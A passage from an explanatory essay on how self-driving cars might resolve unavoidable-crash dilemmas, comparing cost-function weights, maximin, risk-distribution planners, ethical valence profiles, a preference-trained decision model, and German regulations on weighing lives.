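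Wang concedes that ordinary computer programs have never been able to recognise a hard choice, and that people have been happy enough to use them. One reason to worry about this limitation in a car is that the right answer may be a range. A panel of ethicists could be completely certain that several weights on the passenger's risk are acceptable and that none is uniquely correct, but a planner with one cost function could not follow that advice.

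Learning from human drivers does not solve this problem either. A driver who brakes in lane may think that option is better, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and come to prefer it after reflection. Her behaviour looks the same in all three cases, so a planner that learns from it could mistake an arbitrary pick for a considered preference. Wang also thinks that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, as they would have distrusted Sartre's student if he had found it easy to choose between staying with his mother and going to war.

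### A jury of cost functions

Wang's remedy draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury in which each juror has a different but permissible ranking. The software would contain an ensemble of cost functions with slightly different weights, and would rank one option above another only if every function did.

Suppose the designers consider any value of w from 0.40 to 0.50 permissible. At 0.40, the cost function gives 0.132 for A and 0.158 for B, so A is better. At 0.50, it gives 0.160 for A and 0.135 for B, so B is better. Because the cost functions rank the options differently, the software marks the choice as hard. Their rankings still differ when A+ replaces A. The passenger's risk in option A has to fall below 0.25 before every cost function favours steering into the wall. The ensemble therefore behaves like the person who was unmoved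 by the small improvement, but it can respond to a large one. It would also handle Kohler's case correctly, because his three options come out equal under any weights that treat the three people alike.

A permissible range may be less arbitrary than a single number, but the designers still have to choose exactly where it ends. If they stopped at 0.45 instead of 0.50, every cost function would favour A and the choice would count as easy. Wang offers the ensemble as a conceptual sketch, does not test it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single cost function.

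A car that recognises a hard choice still needs a way to resolve it. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning new facts. Sartre's student might have done so by rethinking what mattered most to him, which would have made him a somewhat different person. Wang argues that no existing AI agent can revise its objectives like this. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes.

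A car that could revise how much a pedestrian's life counts may not be desirable. Its behaviour would be harder to explain and might depart from what its designers intended. Wang suggests that some trade-offs between values should perhaps always be left to people, even if machines become able to make them.

### Asking a person

Chang thinks people should make these choices. In Chang's terms, A and B may be "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal. (Chang uses "incommensurable" only for things with no common unit of measurement, which can still be easy to rank.) The sorbet and the pie are on a par in taste. There is a real difference between them, but it does not favour either one.

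In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that designers build machines that can recognise hard choices and turn to people for help. In a passage that Wang quotes, Chang writes that the machine should "halt its processing and await human input". The person's role is to commit to an option rather than to supply a missing fact. On Chang's theory, people can make such a commitment when their reasons don't settle a choice, and it gives them a new reason to choose that option. For example, someone for whom careers in medicine and law are on a par gains a new reason to pursue medicine by committing to it.

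Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same theory. Every machine-learning system needs an objective function, which reduces the good and bad features of an outcome to one number. Options that are on a par do not fit on such a scale, so Goodman argues that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. One example is a hiring algorithm that has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and several of the underlying conditions generally cannot be satisfied together. Goodman thinks some of these definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before anyone can program it.

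The ensemble suggests that Goodman's limit applies to single objective functions and not to software in general, since a set of cost functions that rank the options differently can at least represent the lack of an overall ranking. This does not affect Goodman's other claim, that only people can commit. Building a machine that recognises parity would still be difficult. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that A can be on a par with B, and B with A+, even though A+ is better than A. A system could not learn this pattern from a separate rating for each option. It would need a great deal of data about pairs of options.

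Chang's proposal suits decisions such as choosing a career or setting a tax rate, where a machine can wait. But a car keeps moving when its software halts processing, and at 50 km/h it covers nearly 14 metres a second. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay between its driverless taxis and its remote staff at about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A message to an American centre and an immediate reply would therefore take about 0.3 seconds, not counting any time for the person to look at the scene and commit to an option. The car would travel more than four metres in those 0.3 seconds.

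Remote staff are not there for this purpose either. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 of them on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, or one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes a letter in which the company told a US senator that these workers give advice and do not steer. The car cannot rely on somebody inside it either, because that person may need many seconds to take in the situation. UN Regulation 157, reproduced on the MarkLines website, covers cars that keep themselves in lane and can ask the driver to take over. It requires the system to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond.

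So a handover in the last second before a crash is unrealistic. Wang also argues that handing every hard choice to a human would defeat the purpose of automating the car and create serious new dangers.

A manufacturer could instead commit in advance to protecting the pedestrian in cases like this one, and program its cars to choose A over B. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that this removes the difficulty. The car would no longer treat A and B as a hard choice, but a slightly different crash might pose another. Suppose the pedestrian's risk from braking in lane is 0.18 instead of 0.25. Weights of 0.30 and 0.42 on the passenger both make the car choose A in the original case, but in the new one the first sends it into the wall and the second makes it brake in lane. The manufacturer must then either make a new commitment or let the weight it chose for one crash decide all the others.

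Laitinen and Sahlgren also question whether designers have the standing to make such a commitment for other people. They compare the situation to a meeting, where nobody can make the group's decision for it beforehand. A user who adjusts the car's settings at least commits herself, but the pedestrian has had no say.

### If the difficulty is only ignorance

Epistemicists think that either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, and that people find the choice hard only because they do not know which is true. On this view, w has a correct value, so a weighted sum is the right kind of tool, and the only worry is that the engineers may have chosen the wrong value.

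The planner's job would be much easier if there were one true weight. Suppose a designer thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.50. Each cost is linear in w, so its average over that range is its value at the midpoint, 0.45. There A costs 0.1460 and B costs 0.1465, so A is very slightly better on the designer's evidence. The ensemble would mark the same choice as hard, because it treats the weights as equally permissible and not as guesses at one true value.

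Chang's main reply is that a choice can be hard even for someone who has all the relevant information. People are authorities on how things taste to them, so someone who finds neither dessert tastier, with or without the cream, is not overlooking a fact. The same could be true of someone choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. This argument is persuasive about desserts and perhaps about headaches, but less persuasive about the crash, because nobody has the same kind of authority on what a car owes to two strangers.

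Chang also replies that people do not need to know that neither option is better, only to be certain enough for practical purposes. But Chang accepts that this standard rises with the stakes, which here are two people's lives. Wang says that most philosophers who work on hard choices reject epistemicism, at least for cases like that of Sartre's student. Still, a designer could reasonably be less sure that A and B are incommensurable than that the sorbet and the pie are.

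### If any choice will do

If the car may pick either option, it might not matter which of these views is right. Laitinen and Sahlgren think the idea that a robot facing a hard choice should treat both options as good enough and flip a coin deserves a closer look. Danaher defends a related view in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that when autonomous machines cause harm, it is sometimes welcome that nobody is responsible, although many people worry about such gaps.

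Chang disagrees about flipping a coin, arguing in *Human in the Loop!* that it is always permissible when the options are uncertain or cannot be compared, but that in a hard choice the relation between the options never makes it permissible. Wang thinks this is too strict. Someone who cannot decide between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona may as well toss a coin, though that would have been a poor way for Sartre's student to choose. A choice between a passenger's life and a pedestrian's is surely more like the student's.

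Chang allows that a person can have other grounds for flipping a coin, such as saving time. That is a very good reason for a car with a second left before a crash, but not for its designers, who could have spent years on the question. If they decide on a coin flip after thinking it through, they at least have a policy they can explain, unlike designers who leave the choice to a weight that someone set to make lane changes smoother.

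The software would have to toss the coin once and keep to the result. The planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, for example, carries out only the first step of its plan and then plans again. If it tossed a new coin each time, the car might start to swerve, change back to braking and do neither properly. A fair coin would give the passenger an average risk of death of 0.16 and the pedestrian one of 0.135. Those risks are much closer together than under either option alone, but they add up to 0.295 expected deaths per crash, compared with 0.27 if the car always braked in lane.

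## One collision handled under several programmed rules

The crash in the previous section involved two people and two options, so a single weight was enough to decide between them. When more people are at risk, designers also have to choose what kind of rule to apply. Suppose a tree has fallen across the road in front of a self-driving car with one passenger. Three pedestrians are on one side of the tree and a cyclist is on the other, and the law treats the car's three options alike. The table gives each person's risk of serious injury.

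| Option | Passenger | Each of the three pedestrians | Cyclist | Total risk | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: hit the tree | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2: swerve towards the pedestrians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3: swerve towards the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A rule that minimises total risk chooses option 1. A rule that minimises the highest individual risk chooses option 2, where nobody's risk is above 0.2. A rule that protects the passenger chooses option 3. No option dominates another, so the designers cannot discard any of them without taking a moral position.

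A small change to the case can also alter the result under one rule but not another. If the car carries a second passenger with the same risks as the first, the total risks for the three options become 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Minimising total risk now sends the car towards the cyclist, as protecting the passengers does, while minimising the highest individual risk still leads to option 2. Engineers who tested only the version with two passengers could not tell whether the car was minimising the risk to everyone or only to its passengers.

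Tolksdorf and colleagues have designed a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users when it minimises risk. In this case, option 3 is best from the passenger's perspective. Options 1 and 3 are equally safe for the pedestrians, and options 1 and 2 are equally safe for the cyclist. No option is best from every perspective, so the designers would still need a way to combine the perspectives.

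### Protecting whoever is in most danger

The philosopher Derek Leben defends a version of the rule that favours option 2. It is named after John Rawls, who asked what principles people would agree to if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), Leben imagines the people in a crash bargaining without knowing who will be the passenger and who the pedestrian. The car's software then works as follows.

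1. It estimates each person's probability of surviving each manoeuvre.
2. For each manoeuvre, it finds the lowest of these probabilities.
3. It chooses the manoeuvre for which that lowest probability is highest.

This procedure is called maximin, because it maximises the minimum. If the risks in the table were risks of death, the lowest chances of survival would be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, so the car would choose option 2. When two manoeuvres tie, Leben compares the next-lowest chances. Suppose one manoeuvre is certain to kill one person and another is certain to kill five. The lowest chance of survival is zero either way, but comparing the next-lowest chances favours saving the five.

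The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) contrasts Leben's proposal with a "Randian algorithm", in which the driver's interests take priority over those of pedestrians. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben gives a broader reason for preferring maximin. He sees moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested creatures, and thinks engineers should work on that problem directly instead of copying human moral psychology.

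Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that we have reason to reject Leben's proposal. Rawls's bargainers were dividing up primary goods, the things people want whatever their other plans. Survival is surely a primary good, but a probability of survival is less obviously one. If it is not, Leben's bargainers are choosing between gambles, and they need a reason to choose so cautiously.

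Keeling's argument also uses the Archimedean property, a standard assumption about rational preferences. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the property implies that a gamble offering A with a small enough chance of C is still better than B. People accept such a gamble when they drive across town for a better meal despite a tiny risk of a fatal crash. Someone who judged every gamble by its worst possible outcome would stay at home. Leben's software is less extreme because it compares probabilities of survival, so it treats a tiny risk of death as tiny. But if the bargainers accept such gambles in the rest of their lives, it is harder to explain why they would choose maximin.

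They might well choose a different rule. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1953 that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would want the best average outcome. A bargainer with a one-in-five chance of being each person in the table faces an average risk of 0.10 under option 1, 0.14 under option 2 and 0.12 under option 3. On this reasoning, the same thought experiment supports option 1, hitting the tree.

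Maximin also ignores how many people are in danger, except to break ties. If there were thirty pedestrians instead of three, each facing a risk of 0.2, option 2 would cause an expected 6.1 serious injuries, compared with 0.5 for option 1. The rule would still choose option 2. A defender could reply that no pedestrian facing a risk of 0.2 has as strong a complaint as a passenger facing 0.5, and that thirty weaker complaints do not add up to a stronger one. This rule and the rule that minimises total risk differ mainly in whether they add up complaints across people.

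### Several principles in one formula

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines several principles instead of choosing one. In a press release on Presseportal, Poszler said that relying only on traditional ethical theories had led to a dead end, because in many traffic situations a car has to violate one principle or another. The planner therefore distributes risk among road users, in ordinary driving as well as in emergencies.

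For each candidate path, the planner calculates every road user's risk as R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the estimated harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact. It distinguishes people inside vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, but leaves out age, gender and other personal characteristics. Because p × H changes along the path, the planner uses its highest value.

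The planner rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, such as a dangerous attempt to overtake a cyclist, as long as it has a better alternative. It ranks the acceptable paths by risk, comfort and progress. If no path is acceptable, as would probably be true with the fallen tree, it ranks them by risk alone. The cost of risk is:

J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all road users.
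- J_E is the average difference between two people's risks, so it penalises inequality.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
- J_R is a discount for the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

The w terms are weights. The doctoral thesis *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) derived their values from a survey: 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for inequality and 0.35 for greatest harm. Applying these weights to the fallen tree requires one more piece of information, because the table does not separate the probability of a collision from the harm it would do.

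Suppose first that every collision is certain, so that each person's harm equals the risk in the table. With J_M raised to the power of 1 and nobody responsible, the options score 0.252, 0.156 and 0.302. The planner picks the lowest score and swerves towards the pedestrians. Now keep everyone's overall risk the same, but suppose that each pedestrian's risk of 0.2 is a 25% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.8, and that the cyclist's 0.6 is a 75% chance of the same harm. The scores become 0.252, 0.366 and 0.372, so the planner hits the tree. Leben's rule, like the planner, uses a principle called maximin, but it would treat the two cases alike.

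The discount for responsibility can also change the result. If the cyclist had gone through a red light and the planner discounted that risk by half, option 3 would contribute 0.3 to the total instead of 0.6. A planner that minimised total risk would then swerve towards the cyclist, as it would with any discount above one-sixth. Geisslinger and colleagues never discount a person's risk completely, and they accept that software cannot reliably judge blame, such as whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is careless or fleeing danger.

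The planner was tested in 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights on the principles. By comparison, a planner that minimised only the car's own risk protected the car only slightly better and exposed pedestrians and cyclists to considerably more risk. Geisslinger's thesis reports a similar test with the survey weights. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated accidents.

| What the planner minimised | Harm to the self-driving car | Harm to all other road users | Harm to pedestrians and cyclists (included in the previous column) | Total harm |
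|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| The car's own risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risk | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| The three principles combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined version increased harm to the car by 0.51 and reduced harm to everyone else by 0.84. Most of that benefit seems to come from considering other people's risk at all, since minimising average risk did about as well. The extra principles reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists from 1.58 to 1.50 but slightly increased total harm.

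Minimising the greatest possible harm did worse for every group than minimising average risk or inequality. This may be because the rule ignores how likely a collision is, so the planner can choose a probable crash to avoid a slightly worse but very unlikely one. The result does not count directly against Leben's rule, which accounts for probability.

The simulations are a poor guide to how much harm each planner would cause on real roads. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so Geisslinger could not meaningfully test the discount for responsibility. Some scenarios were designed to be nearly impossible, and the winning planners in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other. The differences between the rules were usually hard to see in any one scenario, but in some the preferred paths were more than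 ten metres apart after two seconds.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to a social consensus and note that countries or even individuals may want different ones. Such weights seem able to at least describe many people's views, since 80.6% of the survey's participants gave answers consistent with some combination of the three principles, compared with about 7% for random answers. But the participants did not all favour the same combination, so an average of their weights may satisfy few of them.

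### Claims, valences and profiles

Ethical Valence Theory instead lets designers replace the whole rule while keeping the same measurements. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that every road user has a claim not to be harmed by the car. The more severe the person's injury would be, the stronger the claim. A valence is a separate ranking of road users by how acceptable the public finds it to protect them. A moral profile is the rule that combines claims and valences, usually by balancing the people inside the car against those outside.

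The software measures harm by multiplying the change in speed a person would undergo by a number for how vulnerable that person is. It then allows for the chance that a manoeuvre goes wrong. In one simulation, a car with three people inside is travelling at 15 metres a second, or 54 km/h. It can swerve left into another car, go straight on into a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. The car has an 80% chance of carrying out the manoeuvre it attempts, and if it tries to go straight on, it has a 10% chance of hitting the other car and a 10% chance of hitting the wall. The harm to its occupants would be 8.77 from the other car, 15.80 from the wall and nothing from the pedestrian. Their expected harm from going straight on is therefore:

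0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46

If the car aims for the wall, their expected harm is 12.64. The pedestrian's expected harm is 12.57 if the car goes straight on and 1.57 if it aims for the wall.

Evans and colleagues tried two profiles. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the road user with the highest valence, here the young pedestrian, unless the risk to the car's occupants is severe. "Threshold egoism" protects the occupants unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. A risk counts as severe when the change in speed exceeds 6.94 metres a second for a pedestrian, or 7.78 for people in a frontal crash between vehicles. They ran the simulation again at half the speed.

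| Profile | At 15 metres a second | At 7.5 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

The altruistic car hits the pedestrian at the higher speed, when the collision is more likely to be fatal. At that speed every option is severe for the occupants, so the car switches to protecting them. The egoistic car switches to protecting the pedestrian, because the danger to the pedestrian has become severe. Neither profile protects the pedestrian at both speeds, and anyone going by the profiles' names would probably mispredict the faster crash.

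The simulation shows how the software works but not whether the public would accept either profile. It also ranked young and old pedestrians above adult ones, which conflicts with the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. Evans and colleagues acknowledge such restrictions and suggest that ranking by type of road user, such as pedestrian or cyclist, might comply.

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* applies the theory to three more rules. The contractarian rule, which also draws on Rawls, minimises the largest expected harm as long as everyone else's stays below a danger threshold. It also requires the car to obey the traffic code and spare people who had no part in the events. With a threshold of 0.3, the rule would select option 2 for the fallen tree if the pedestrians counted as involved. If they were bystanders on the pavement, it would forbid swerving towards them.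 When the software cannot keep the harms below the threshold, it uses the valences to determine who most needs protection.

The utilitarian rule minimises the sum of everyone's expected harm. The egalitarian rule multiplies each person's expected harm by a measure of how unequal the outcomes are, so the car is less likely to single out one person to save the rest. Designers can turn the valences into weights in any of these rules. If each pedestrian counted more than 2.5 times as much as the passenger or the cyclist, the highest weighted risk in option 2 would rise above 0.5, and a rule that minimises the highest weighted risk would choose option 1. In ordinary driving, the weights can also make the car slow down or leave more room around people with stronger claims.

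Both papers conclude that no single profile will settle the matter permanently. They treat the choice of profile and of valences as ways for people to control the car's behaviour. They predict that those choices will change with the law and public opinion, and leave open how to choose between profiles.

### A rule learned from human judgements

Designers wrote the rules described so far as formulas. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried to train a program on people's moral judgements instead. The program takes over from the car's usual software when braking cannot prevent a collision, and chooses to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The team wrote 200 collision scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers describing details such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each path.

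Two people compared pairs of responses and said which was more ethical. A program called a reward model learned to give each response a score S that would predict their choices. It estimated the probability that a person would prefer response A to response B as 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is one point higher. The driving program then learned by trial and error to earn a high reward, with 70% of the reward based on the learned score and the rest on basic safety rules.

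In the utilitarian version, the correct answer was the manoeuvre with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The program trained with human feedback chose it in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human feedback and rewarded the program directly, its accuracy reached 90.3%. According to them, the program did worse with human feedback because it learned the raters' preference for self-sacrifice or inaction over actively redirecting harm.

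The evidence for that explanation is weak. The program trained with human feedback never swerved left, although swerving left was correct in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice or for staying on course does not explain why it would avoid swerving left but not right. The correct answers also counted only pedestrian casualties, so sacrificing the passenger to save pedestrians should not have lowered the score. Mbrice and colleagues report that the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned accidental patterns in the raters' answers. With two raters from a college population, they cannot tell whether an answer reflects a widely shared moral view or a personal quirk.

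The Kantian version learned its task reliably, but the task was always to stay on course. A program that ignored every fact about the scenario would have done just as well. Mbrice and colleagues treat this version only as a check that the training worked. It also reflects very little of Kant's ethics, since it would keep a car on course towards three people even if the road beside them was empty.

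Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, had proposed a more cautious way to learn from people. People would score possible crashes without time pressure, and a neural network would learn from the scores within fixed limits, such as the rule that injury is preferable to death. Goodall warned that a learning system might copy how people behave instead of what they believe is right. The Ethical Decision Head has a further problem because its designers judged the human feedback against a utilitarian answer they had chosen in advance. A low score therefore means only that the program departed from that answer, which may or may not have been morally better than the program's choice.

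### When road users respond to the rule

In Lin's example, a car that minimises injury hits the motorcyclist who is wearing a helmet. Goodall made the same point before Lin, and added that such a car would also hit the vehicle with the higher safety rating, so people who paid for safety become targets. If the software minimises repair costs, it will steer towards the cheaper car.

Better information could make the unfairness worse. Goodall cites crash statistics showing that in similar collisions a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of about the same age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that recognised these differences and aimed only to minimise deaths would tend to steer towards young, sober men.

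The helmet rule can even fail by its own standard once riders know about it. Suppose the car must hit one of two riders, and a collision seriously injures 40% of riders with helmets and 60% of those without. The car hits the rider with the lower risk, or chooses at random if both have the same protection. The table gives one rider's risk of serious injury.

| | The other rider wears a helmet | The other rider does not |
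|---|---|---|
| This rider wears a helmet | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| This rider does not | 0 | 0.3 |

In these crashes, each rider is safer without a helmet, whatever the other does. If both riders therefore stop wearing helmets, their combined risk rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The rule would then increase injuries overall, even though it minimises injury in each crash. Few riders would give up their helmets for this reason, because helmets protect them in many other accidents, but the rule still gives them an incentive to do so.

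Aiming for the rider without a helmet would remove this incentive, but Evans and colleagues object that the car would then seem to punish people for breaking the law. They suggest it might be wiser to ignore helmets. A car that chose between the riders at random would expose a rider to a risk of 0.2 with a helmet and 0.3 without, so wearing one would always be safer. But when only one rider has a helmet, the combined risk is 0.5, compared with 0.4 if the car always hit the helmeted rider.

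### The same rule in two cars

A rule that works for one car can also go wrong when a second car follows it. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yew (2021) imagine four pedestrians stranded on a four-lane road and two self-driving cars heading towards them, unable to stop. Each car can pull left, go straight, or pull right into a bus. If neither pulls right, the outcome depends on what both cars do.

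| | Second car pulls left | Second car goes straight on |
|---|---|---|
| First car pulls left | The pedestrians die | The cars collide head-on |
| First car goes straight on | The cars collide head-on | The pedestrians die |

Naumov and Yew apply a rule that Christoph von Hugo, a manager at Mercedes-Benz, described in 2016 as "Save the one in the car". The company later withdrew it, saying that German law does not permit a decision that favours one person over another. In Naumov and Yew's version, a car may not choose any action that is guaranteed to kill more of its own occupants than necessary. Pulling right would certainly kill them, so the rule forbids it. Pulling left and going straight on are both allowed, because neither is certain to kill the occupants; the outcome also depends on the other car's choice. Two cars that both obey the rule can therefore still collide and kill their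 occupants.

If the cars communicate and apply the rule jointly, however, they must both pull left or both go straight on, which saves all their occupants and kills the pedestrians. Suppose each car has one occupant. If the cars choose separately and at random between the two permitted actions, two occupants die half the time and four pedestrians die the other half, an average of three deaths. If they apply the rule jointly, four pedestrians always die. Leaving the buses aside, cars cooperating to minimise total deaths would have to collide deliberately.

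Mercedes cars that decide jointly might also sacrifice one occupant to save two in another Mercedes. Naumov and Yew think this would contradict von Hugo's promise to the cars' own passengers, so they take the policy to apply to each vehicle separately. But on that reading, it does nothing to prevent the head-on collision.

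## German and UN rules for crashes that cannot be avoided

Carmakers cannot choose freely among these rules. In 2016 Germany's transport minister set up an ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Its members included lawyers and philosophers. The commission published a list of ethical rules in 2017, and the German parliament made some of them binding in 2021. Rules 7, 8 and 9 concern crashes in which someone or something will be harmed whatever the car does.

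Rule 7 puts human life above every other legal interest. A car must damage property or harm an animal if that is necessary to protect people, so a car that cannot avoid both a cyclist and an empty parked van must hit the van.

Rule 8 concerns what the commission called genuine dilemmas, such as a decision between one human life and another. The commission wrote that these decisions depend on the actual situation, so nobody can clearly standardise them, "nor can they be programmed such that they are ethically unquestionable". It reasoned that under criminal law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may consider the special circumstances afterwards and decide that the driver was not to blame. The commission did not think anyone could readily turn such a judgement into a general instruction beforehand. Kohler's answer about the driver who can only choose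 which person to kill has the same limitation.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving used "genuine dilemma" more loosely than philosophers do. If W. D. Ross was right that the situation determines which duty prevails, a decision can have a correct answer even if it cannot be standardised. Rule 8 of the commission's report also gives manufacturers nothing they can program, although the car will still steer somewhere in such a crash.

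Rule 9 forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims, which means counting people against each other so that fewer die. But the commission added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It also said that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. In Nyholm and Smids's truck case, this last requirement seems to protect the elderly man on the pavement, even though swerving into him would save five passengers.

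### Where the commission disagreed

A ban on offsetting victims is hard to reconcile with permission to reduce their number, and the commission's members could not agree on a consistent explanation. In their report, they first argue for reducing the number. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. If a program lowered every road user's risk equally, it would have been in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people it later killed. Minimising the number of victims might then be compatible with human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution declares inviolable.

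The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It regarded each individual as "sacrosanct" and held that nobody has a duty of solidarity to die for others, even if that is the only way to save them.

The commission then said that cases might be different when several lives are already in immediate danger. If a car is about to kill three people but can steer so that it kills only one or two, doing so might be permissible. The report records that the experts disagreed about this.

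It is not obvious who counts as already in danger. A pedestrian in the next lane is safe if the car keeps straight, but may be in danger if it is skidding and could end up in either lane. A planner that predicts movements as a spread of probabilities will assign some risk to almost everyone nearby. Engineers would need a threshold for that risk before they could apply the commission's exception.

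### The hijacked aircraft

The commission drew on a February 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court for its ban on offsetting. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament had passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. The court struck down that power on two grounds. The federal government lacked the constitutional authority to use the military in this way, and the power violated the human dignity of the passengers and crew, because a state that kills victims who cannot escape in order to rescue people on the ground treats them as mere objects.

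The court rejected two arguments for the Act. The first was that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, but the court held that human life has the same protection however little of it remains. The second was that people who board an aircraft accept that it might be shot down, which the court dismissed as an unrealistic fiction. The court did not extend the dignity objection to an aircraft with only hijackers on board, since they are responsible for the danger they created.

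Shooting down a hijacked airliner differs from a car crash because it is a deliberate attack on identifiable people and is practically certain to kill them. A car's planning software usually compares estimates of collision and injury, which are uncertain. The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair therefore argues that software in a crash mostly weighs chances of avoiding harm against each other, not lives. People on the road also pose broadly similar risks to one another every day, while airline passengers and the spectators in a stadium targeted by hijackers do not.

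The contrast weakens as the probability of death rises. If a planner calculates that swerving has a 95% chance of killing a particular pedestrian, the pedestrian's position is similar to that of the aircraft passengers. Not knowing the victims' names does not distinguish the cases either, because parliament did not know who would be on the aircraft when it passed the Aviation Security Act.

### The Road Traffic Act

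In 2021 Germany became the first country to regulate such crashes by statute. Section 1e(2) of its Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system, and point 2 sets three conditions for it:

- (a) The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take account of their importance, and human life has the highest priority.
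- (c) If it cannot avoid harming one human life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

Clause (a) reflects the commission's rule 2, which aims to reduce harm until traffic causes none. Clause (b) comes from rule 7, and clause (c) from the ban on personal distinctions in rule 9. Parliament did not adopt the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another, nor did it require a car to save as many people as possible.

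Clause (b) is hard to apply when harms are uncertain. Suppose a car can steer into a wall, with a 30% chance of breaking its passenger's leg, or brake in its lane, with a 0.1% chance of killing a pedestrian. With the scores used earlier, 20 for a broken leg and 100 for a death, the expected harm is 6 for hitting the wall and 0.1 for braking, so a planner that multiplies harm by probability will brake. But if the highest priority means that avoiding any risk of death always comes before avoiding a lesser injury, the car has to hit the wall, even if the pedestrian's risk is one in a million. Hardly anyone drives by that standard. The clause does not specify how to weigh a risk of death against a risk of injury, so manufacturers have to decide.

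Kirchmair thinks a law meant for software must contain numbers. In their 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Paulo and Kirchmair put the point as "Regulation needs to talk to code". Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, agrees but complains that they only hint at how to do it. Paulo and Kirchmair's book stages a debate between a principled lawyer and a sceptical philosopher, and Hölzer adds an engineer who asks how anyone would build what they propose.

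Clause (c) plainly stops a car from choosing between Lin's 8-year-old girl and 80-year-old woman by their ages. It is less clear whether it stops a car from choosing between the motorcyclists by their helmets, because a helmet is something a rider has put on and may not count as a personal characteristic. An injury model poses a harder problem, because using age would make its predictions more accurate but would also steer the car towards younger people. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving age out, which makes the estimate cruder.

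### People inside and outside the car

The Mercedes manager who said in 2016 that the company's cars would save the person inside also influenced German law. A 2022 ordinance that fills in the details of the statute includes a provision known as the "Mercedes rule". If a car can avoid endangering its occupants' lives only by endangering other road users or uninvolved third parties, it must not put protecting its occupants above protecting the people outside.

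This rules out a planner that gives extra weight to its passenger's life. In the earlier crash between a passenger and a pedestrian, any weight above 0.5 on the passenger's risk would be unlawful. With equal weights, that car braked in its lane, while a passenger weight of 0.44 would make it steer into the wall. Both settings appear to comply, since the ordinance forbids giving the pedestrian less weight than the passenger but does not require giving her more.

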